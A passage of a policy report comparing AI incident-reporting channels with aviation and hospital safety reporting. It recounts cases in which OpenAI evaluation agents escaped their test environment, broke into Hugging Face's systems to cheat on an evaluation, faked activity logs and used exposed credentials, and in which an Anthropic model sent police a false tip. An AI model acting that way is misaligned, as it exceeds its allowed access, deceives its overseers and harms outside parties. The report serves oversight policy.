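It described disclosure as a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force also has no statutory authority. But Emil Michael, the defence official the force put in charge of designing the reporting process, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, according to The Information's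 *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

The process may not appear for some time, since *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of the force's work to mid-October. Meanwhile, three federal agencies have issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and two security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency.

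Their guidance introduces the term *control incident* for an event in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. Actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, do not count as the main cause of a control incident. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent can't alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

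This definition is much wider than California's, but companies are free to ignore it.

Hoefer describes another Anthropic case that shows why it matters when a deadline starts. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A company in that position could meet a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery, even though the police had held the false report for more than two months.

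Hoefer also warns that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer, because it records what the company knew and when. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits would not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing.

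### The official channels compared

| Recipient | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers; the public may | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent public threat | Yes |
| New York's DIGIT | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
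| EU AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, though the code is voluntary |
| National authorities in the EU | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
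| US task force | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | The force says so, but has named no penalty |
| NIST and two security agencies | AI developers | Control incident or near miss | None known | No |

### Who learned of the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

The best test of these channels so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but agents running on them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

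Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. By 21 July OpenAI had notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that the agents had also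 used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and that it was notifying the owners of those services directly.

California required no report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Nobody was killed or injured. The closest match on the law's list of reportable incidents is probably deception of the developer, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs, but they did so during an evaluation, which may be why the clause did not apply.

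At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check because the reports are confidential. California's Attorney General has since opened his own investigation into the hack.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think-tank policy brief. It is less clear whether the company had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duties, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 covers only models already on the market. He considers this a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

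That argument fits the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since OpenAI did not describe Sol as a pre-release model. Agents running on Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. A regulator might reasonably ask for a report on Sol's role even if the research model was exempt.

### How METR came to investigate

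In late July METR, the non-profit evaluator, proposed that AI companies log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, The Decoder reported. It then reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate this incident; none of these authorities had sent it.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs from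 May.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free access to its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed the models to read around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many millions of words or word fragments long. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol. California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item that SB 813's author reposted, points out that this model came from the same family that took part in the attack. The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

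OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. OpenAI later invited the team back twice and gave it a much fuller set of records after METR described gaps in its earlier drafts.

In a footnote about METR's incentives, the investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but an investigator can depend on a company for access even if the company doesn't pay it. If OpenAI had refused access, neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting rules would have required an independent investigation.

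### Industry channels and the SAFE proposal

Some developers already exchange information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to tamper with frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the practical details of the agreement unclear. OpenAI has also begun to publish cases. In September 2026, it set out a voluntary framework in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

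The most ambitious industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published it as a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. The draft comes from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations formed a week earlier. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

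Participating organisations would report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify affected organisations, look for common causes and publish recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

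In *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, criticises SAFE because the companies whose systems fail would also run the exchange. He contrasts it with NASA's aviation reporting system, to which he once reported his own mistake after misunderstanding an instruction and clipping restricted airspace. He was willing to report it because NASA is a public body with no power to punish pilots and no commercial stake.

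He worries more that whoever builds the system will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons are shared outside the network, and that those choices will be hard to change by the end of a pilot phase. He compares this with the management of internet domain names, where private coordination began in 1998 and took almost 20 years to gain international legitimacy. He wants public-interest institutions to help design the incident categories from the start, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved does not decide alone.

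A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots report to NASA because doing so gives them limited immunity, and doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after a summer of escaped agents. Air traffic controllers can also see a plane stray off course whether or not the pilot reports it, but the public learned about the AI cases only when companies chose to disclose them. He asked what SAFE could offer a company in return for reporting.

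Accascina agreed that this was a good point but said SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". This doesn't resolve the problem, because a common record benefits everyone once it exists but gives no company a reason to be the first to describe its own failures.

Older proposals were meant to give developers a reason to report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Under a regulated version, the law would also protect them from liability arising from what they report.

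### Proposals for further channels

Banks and electricity companies warn one another about cyberattacks through industry information-sharing centres. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass information about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. Such a centre may be of limited use when an AI agent misbehaves without an attacker being involved. Wei and Heim read the plan's recommendation on incident response as mostly about security, with little on safety or rights.

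A different proposal deals with flaws that affect several developers. A *flaw* is a weakness that could lead to an incident, such as a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The same prompt often works on other companies' models, so a researcher who finds one may have to contact each company separately, and some may have no procedure for receiving such reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a disclosure coordination centre that would pass one standardised report to every affected developer. This would help most with flaws that outsiders find.

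Neither plan covers people who run AI on their own computers. Some developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and the developer cannot see what a downloaded copy does. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law misses these risks because it defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They would also collect reports from everyone along the supply chain, make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

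Wei and Heim describe a similar system for US pesticide safety. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments contribute information, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer. Drug safety reporting has a simpler design, in which the MedWatch system gives different groups of people different forms but collects the reports in one place. There are also independent public databases of AI incidents, but Wei and Heim find that they lack industry support and often don't include enough detail to learn from a case.

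### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, takes the Hugging Face case as evidence that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported or investigated. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
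4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would probably have made the biggest difference in July, because it would have settled whether an internal test of an unreleased model counts. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it.

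The third raises the question of who decides which investigators are independent and what they may look at when the law requires an independent investigation. When investigations are voluntary, the developer can decide both, as OpenAI did in July. A government that did not want to leave those decisions to the developer could run the investigation itself or designate outside bodies to do it.

### Separate origins

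These channels developed separately, without an overall design. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rule requires AI services to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. California's mandate was a compromise reached after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would also have required annual outside audits. The federal demand came a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, and the SAFE plan was drafted within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion.

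All the official channels in the table send reports to government bodies. California's planned IVOs will assess AI systems, but SB 53 reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum are outside bodies, but companies created them, and no public authority backs their role as the FAA backs NASA's.

The federal government may be moving closer to designation. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the White House plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow leading AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also received incident reports, the companies would be reporting to an officially approved body that they ran themselves.

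## How does aviation divide reporting and certification among outside bodies?

In the United States, NASA takes confidential reports from individual pilots, mechanics and controllers. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the regulator, the FAA. A non-profit company analyses data from almost all of these airlines. The European Union relies more on compulsory reports, which end up in one central database. For aircraft certification, the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work.

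### Confidential reports to NASA

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because pilots would not report to the FAA. It began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the agency not to seek the original reports. NASA is advised on how to run the system by a committee from across aviation, which includes the FAA and the accident investigators of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

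Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. She fills in a form, usually online, with her name and contact details on a detachable strip at the top. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. If it reveals an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
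2. They group it with any other reports of the same event, such as one from the air traffic controller, to form a single record.
3. If the report merits full analysis, an analyst codes it under a standard set of categories and may phone the pilot with questions.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as her receipt and removes everything that could identify her.
5. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

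The analysts are mostly former pilots, controllers and mechanics. They can question a reporter only while they still have the identification strip, so confidentiality limits follow-up. NASA does not verify the reports, and tells users so in *ASRS Database Online*. The database is good for finding hazards but can't show how common they are, because reporting is voluntary.

NASA cannot order a repair. When it sent an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport in 2023, the airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. According to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026), NASA's reporting system has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

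Reports came in at about 400 a month in the early years and now generally exceed 10,000 a month. Recent counts were slightly lower, at 8,846 in February 2026 and, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), 9,881 in April. Airline and air taxi pilots filed about half of the April reports, and air traffic controllers filed 347.

### What a reporter gets in return

The FAA may not use a report made to NASA, or anything derived from it, to penalise someone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA sends those reports, with names attached, to the FAA and to either the NTSB (for accidents) or the Department of Justice (for crimes).

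The FAA may still learn about the pilot's climb from radar or a controller. In that case it can open an investigation and find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified;
- no FAA enforcement action has found her in violation in the previous five years;
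- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof. NASA keeps no copy of it, so it cannot later be made to reveal who reported.

This gives pilots a reason to report quickly, even if they doubt the report will improve safety. However, the waiver protects only against FAA penalties, so an employer can still discipline the pilot and a passenger can still sue.

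### Airlines' own programmes

Many airline employees report to their company first, through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Air Facts Journal reports that more than 500 organisations have ASAP agreements with the FAA. At a typical airline, a three-person committee reviews the reports, with one member each from management, the employees' union and the FAA. They try to agree on whether the programme covers each report and how to respond, for example with extra training or a change to a checklist.

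The FAA can see more through ASAP than through NASA because an FAA representative helps review individual cases. In return, the FAA normally takes no enforcement action over a report that the committee accepts. This is not blanket immunity, as Conklin explains, because committees exclude reports that involve intentional disregard for safety, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. NASA's protection is more predictable, since a pilot can't know in advance whether an ASAP committee will accept her report.

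She can get both by writing one report, because airlines can forward ASAP reports to NASA electronically. Most of NASA's reports now arrive this way. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* gives an upper estimate of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 (85%). Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

Small companies can share a programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry non-profit, runs an ASAP that had 292 participating members in the first half of 2025. In the whole of 2025 it received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, according to the foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying had become safer but acknowledges that people may have been reporting less. Any AI reporting body would have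 the same difficulty interpreting a fall in reports.

### One trusted analyst for many airlines

A single airline may see a problem too rarely to recognise a pattern. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007, combines data from many airlines. It started with four, and MITRE reports that it now has 46, which account for over 99% of US airline operations.

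The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates the system. According to Flight Safety Foundation, each airline signs an agreement with MITRE that gives MITRE's analysts access to de-identified ASAP reports and flight recorder data. The analysts combine these with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. They might notice, for example, that pilots of several airlines approach the same runway too fast in the same wind.

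Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can access them directly, according to ASIAS. An airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average but not with a specific rival's. If the analysts find a possible hazard, a working group examines it and passes its findings to a joint government and industry safety team, which can order further study. Other joint teams then develop voluntary remedies.

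The FAA sees the combined results but has restricted access to the underlying data. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA safety inspectors still had limited access to confidential ASIAS data (Guzzetti, 2013, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*). The restriction reassures airlines that inspectors won't use their data to build a case against them, but it also means that an inspector may not know about a problem the airline has already reported to ASIAS.

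The public has even less access to this information. *Sec. 44735* of the US transport code restricts disclosure of ASAP and ASIAS material unless it has been de-identified. In October 2026 the FAA extended similar protection to information that companies volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team, the partnership that oversees ASIAS. Ryan (2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*) notes that the order excludes information about possible crimes, reckless conduct and falsification, and that the FAA may still publish aggregated findings. But the order also covers information on whether companies have made the safety improvements the team recommended. Outsiders may therefore learn about a hazard but be unable to check which companies have fixed it.

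### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's investigation shows that even many reporting systems can achieve little if nobody acts on the reports.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists six systems for reporting safety events, including ASRS, ASAP, a programme for air traffic controllers and an Army system. They had different rules on who could report, whether to remove names and who could read the results. Together they held, on average, more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. Some reports described problems that investigators later found in the collision, such as helicopters flying above the recommended altitude.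 The Army's system contained no near misses there, and helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered collision warnings in airliners' cockpits.

Radar data showed the risk much more clearly. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a plane and a helicopter came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. However, there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Another FAA data system counted 390 a month near the airport, using limits of one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The first estimates from ASIAS also conflicted with later ones. *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* (Broderick) reports that an FAA risk tool that examined more than 800 incidents over three years did not identify a single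 near-collision in Washington's airspace.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, asked "how do we not find this out until after an accident" at a hearing that CBS News covered. Neither the Army nor any airline had identified the risk.

Scattered data only partly explains the collision. The FAA already had the radar records, and it had not adopted changes to the route proposed by a group of local helicopter users. The NTSB included both the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations in its finding of probable cause. A better shared database would have made the danger easier to see, but someone with authority over the route would still have had to change it.

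In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. It also asked the FAA to notify the people involved while useful data still exist, and to share safety information with outside organisations that use the airspace.

### The European Union's central repository

European law requires many reports that would be voluntary in the United States. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes reporting compulsory for listed types of "occurrences", its term for safety-related events, and voluntary for all others. A pilot normally reports to the airline, the airline to the national authority, and the authority to the European Central Repository.

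The law requires every database a report passes through to be compatible with the same software and the same international list of categories, so national authorities and accident investigators throughout the EU can read one another's reports. The reason given in the regulation's preamble is that national systems working in isolation are less effective than a network that can find risks common to several countries.

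According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an organisation has 72 hours to send a compulsory report after someone there recognises that the event is reportable. If its analysis finds a safety risk, the organisation sends preliminary results within 30 days and final results within three months. The authority thus learns what happened and what the organisation did about it, which NASA's system isn't designed to record.

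The protection also differs from the American version. The regulation bars using reports to assign blame, keeps names out of the databases and protects employees from penalties for what they report. It makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and very serious negligence. These rules are part of what aviation calls a *just culture*, in which people can admit honest mistakes but remain responsible for reckless ones. There is no 10-day deadline for a waiver, because reporting the listed events is mandatory.

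Many companies hold several certificates, for example one to fly aircraft and another to maintain them, and a single event can require a report under each. EASA allows one report to cover them all if:

- it contains the information relevant to each certificate;
- it fills in all the compulsory fields and names every certificate holder it covers;
- the same authority supervises all the certificates and has agreed to accept a single report.

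The last condition means that a company with certificates from two authorities may still have to report twice. Within one country, though, EASA's guidance does not allow authorities to impose duplicate duties. A government can appoint different authorities for compulsory reports, voluntary reports and safety oversight, but they must exchange reports. EASA also asks governments to publicise which authority does what.

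A report can also reach an authority that has no power over the company at fault. Suppose a Spanish airline reports a defective valve to Spain's authority, but EASA certified the valve's designer. Spain's authority should inform EASA if it finds that the designer has not heard about the defect or has not dealt with it properly. This makes the authority that received the report responsible for checking that it reaches someone who can act.

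The regulation also allows a small company to pay a specialised organisation to collect, analyse and store its reports, as long as a national authority has approved that organisation. The company must keep appropriate control of the work and remains accountable for it. The approved organisation does not replace the national authority or the central repository.

Countries can apply even a detailed law differently. *Occurrence Reporting* (2021), guidance that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority took over from the EU after Brexit, warns that this can happen when political compromises make legislation vague.

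### The UK's independent alternative

The UK also has a separate confidential scheme, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP). It dates from 1982, and NASA lists it among the foreign systems that apply the ASRS model. An independent charity runs it with some funding from the Civil Aviation Authority. People can use CHIRP when they don't trust their employer with a report or when they have already reported a problem and nothing has changed.

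CHIRP's staff know the reporter's name but keep it confidential. Expert advisers help the staff interpret the concern, and the staff can take it to the airline or the regulator if the reporter consents. They then publish lessons without identifying details.

Unlike NASA's system, CHIRP does not give reporters a formal waiver of penalties, and reporting to it does not fulfil a legal duty to report an occurrence. CHIRP is mainly useful as a second route for concerns that the official one might miss. This is a much smaller task than collecting all the country's reports, and CHIRP can do it without splitting the main database.

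### People who certify on the FAA's behalf

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify the design. This involves thousands of *findings* that a particular part or system complies with a particular rule. US law lets the FAA delegate many of these findings to qualified private individuals, because the agency has too few engineers to make them all.

Some of these people are individual *designees*. An engineer might have authority to approve structural calculations but not electrical systems. Some designees work for the manufacturer, while others are independent consultants hired by applicants. The FAA also appoints doctors to examine pilots' health and examiners to conduct flight tests. A student pilot usually chooses and pays the examiner, much as an AI developer would choose and pay an evaluator under most of the laws described earlier.

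Since 2005 the FAA has also been able to give authority to a whole organisation, under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The organisation sets up a unit whose members make findings for the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA chose Boeing's designees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. Boeing took over selecting and managing them when it received its ODA in 2009.

A manufacturer's ODA unit is part of the manufacturer rather than an outside body. Its members represent the FAA when they make a finding, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions. The equivalent in AI would be a government letting a developer's own safety team approve the developer's models. An IVO of the kind California plans may also depend on a developer for income, but it can have other clients.

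The European Union's *qualified entities* are closer to IVOs. EASA and national authorities can give them certification and oversight tasks after accrediting them, and then supervise them. Under the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, a qualified entity and its inspectors may not take part in designing, making, selling or maintaining the products they check. The inspectors' pay may not depend on how many checks they do or on the results. An authority can let a qualified entity issue certificates on the authority's behalf, but the authority remains responsible for the work.

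European manufacturers also do much of the checking on their own designs, under design organisation approvals from EASA, and outside inspectors do not replace that work. EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a design based on how new, complex and critical it is.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX investigations found

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA engineers assessing the aircraft did not fully understand the change.

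A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about the system, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. About 40 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

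The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the unit. The House of Representatives' transport committee, which published its own investigation in September 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In it, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

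These findings are strong evidence against letting a company supervise the people who check its work, but weaker evidence against delegation in general. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that weaknesses in both certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight, so the FAA's own procedures also failed. An independent assessor who received the same incomplete account of MCAS might have missed the danger too.

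The crashes also damaged trust between regulators. Other authorities had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. EASA did its own review and test flights before letting the aircraft fly again in Europe in January 2021, two months after the FAA had cleared it.

### The 2020 reforms and what followed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept ODA but gave the FAA more control. The FAA must now approve each new member of an ODA unit, and it assigns advisers whom members can speak to directly. Companies may not interfere with members' work for the FAA. Before the FAA can delegate a finding on a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

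The law set up an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety culture, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to make it more independent, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, particularly through decisions on pay and layoffs. Legal protection had not removed the members' conflict of interest as Boeing employees.

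A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than in a delegated design finding. The FAA responded by limiting production of the aircraft and increasing its own inspections.

Boeing has since regained some authority. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. The FAA had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In late September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. This lets the FAA compare the two sets of results while it decides how much to delegate.

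### What AI regulators could copy

The easiest feature to copy is that one report can reach several bodies. An AI company could submit an incident report once and have its system forward a copy to a confidential outside analyst, as airlines do with NASA. This would require an agreed format, but the bodies could use different methods. EASA's rules on single reports and exchanges between authorities could also work for AI, where one event may already concern California, New York and the EU.

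ASIAS offers a way to analyse competitors' data without letting them see one another's. SAFE, the AI industry's proposed exchange, could appoint an outside operator like MITRE rather than have its members do the analysis. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation. A report about an unnamed airline could come from any of 46 participants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and technical details could easily identify one of them.

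NASA's penalty waiver would need more adaptation. It protects individuals who could lose their licences, while the AI reporting laws mostly place duties on companies. An AI engineer has no government licence and may be more afraid of being fired or sued for revealing confidential information. An AI company may also hold the only logs of an incident, which makes staying silent less risky for it than for a pilot. A waiver would be more attractive if there were secure logs that an outside investigator could demand.

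AI has few of the detailed rules and test methods that delegated certification most depends on. A designee who checks the strength of a wing can use rules and methods that engineers have refined over decades. Even then, delegation failed on the 737 MAX over a system whose risks the FAA did not properly understand. With few comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, approved evaluators would have to make more of the judgements that the 2020 law tries to keep under FAA review.

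Aviation can also correct its mistakes because crashes are hard to miss. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, and it usually has wreckage, flight recorders and radar tracks to work from. AI failures sometimes leave no visible damage, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. AI regulators would therefore need to search for incidents, for example by inspecting developers' logs, instead of relying on reports and accidents.

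## What happens when confidential reports can go to many certified organisations?

Pilots have one national confidential reporting system, at NASA, but American hospitals can choose among roughly 100 approved organisations when they report medical errors confidentially. Nearly all the hospitals that joined the scheme found it valuable. However, few of the organisations pass their reports on to the national database that Congress wanted, so it contains only a fraction of them.

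Congress created the scheme in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Six years earlier, the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, had estimated that preventable errors killed up to 98,000 US hospital patients a year. Several states already required hospitals to report serious errors, but mainly to hold them accountable, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Patient Safety Act* (2010). Hospitals were often reluctant to describe their mistakes because they feared lawsuits and professional sanctions. The Act lets them report to a *patient safety organization* (PSO), which analyses errors and advises on how to prevent them. The Act also keeps most of what hospitals report to a PSO out of court.

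### How an organisation becomes a PSO

Almost any organisation can apply to become a PSO. Early PSOs included consulting firms, parts of state hospital associations and companies that sell reporting software. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), exclude health insurers, regulators, bodies that license or accredit hospitals, and bodies that run a compulsory reporting system. This keeps reports away from organisations that could use them against a hospital. A separate unit of a regulator may become a PSO if it shares no staff with the regulator and the regulator does not push hospitals to report to it.

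The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the list of PSOs. An applicant certifies that it meets 15 requirements. Eight are activities it must be able to carry out, such as analysing reports and protecting their confidentiality. The other seven concern the organisation itself. For example:

- its main purpose must be to improve patient safety and the quality of care;
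- its staff must include licensed or certified medical professionals;
- it must have contracts with at least two different hospitals or other care providers in every 24-month period;
- it must disclose any other financial or contractual ties to the hospitals it serves;
- it must collect reports in a standardised way, where practical, so that it can compare similar cases.

Officials at the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) told the Government Accountability Office that they accepted applicants' own statements that they met the requirements for becoming a patient safety organisation (PSO). No accreditor tests the applicant against a standard, whereas in the EU one normally would. AHRQ can inspect a PSO later, with or without warning. A listing lasts three years, after which the PSO must certify that it is doing the work.

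A PSO leaves the list if its term expires, it gives up its status or AHRQ revokes its listing. Before revoking a listing, AHRQ normally tells the PSO what is wrong and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the PSO misses the deadline, it has 30 days to respond in writing to the proposed revocation. AHRQ can use a faster procedure if keeping the PSO on the list would have serious consequences.

The number of listed PSOs grew from 65 in July 2009 to 83 in July 2019 and 108 in 2023. Some PSOs never find two clients and give up their status.

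### One error's route to the national database

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver 50 millilitres of a painkiller an hour instead of 5, and the patient needs emergency treatment. If everyone takes part, the report travels as follows:

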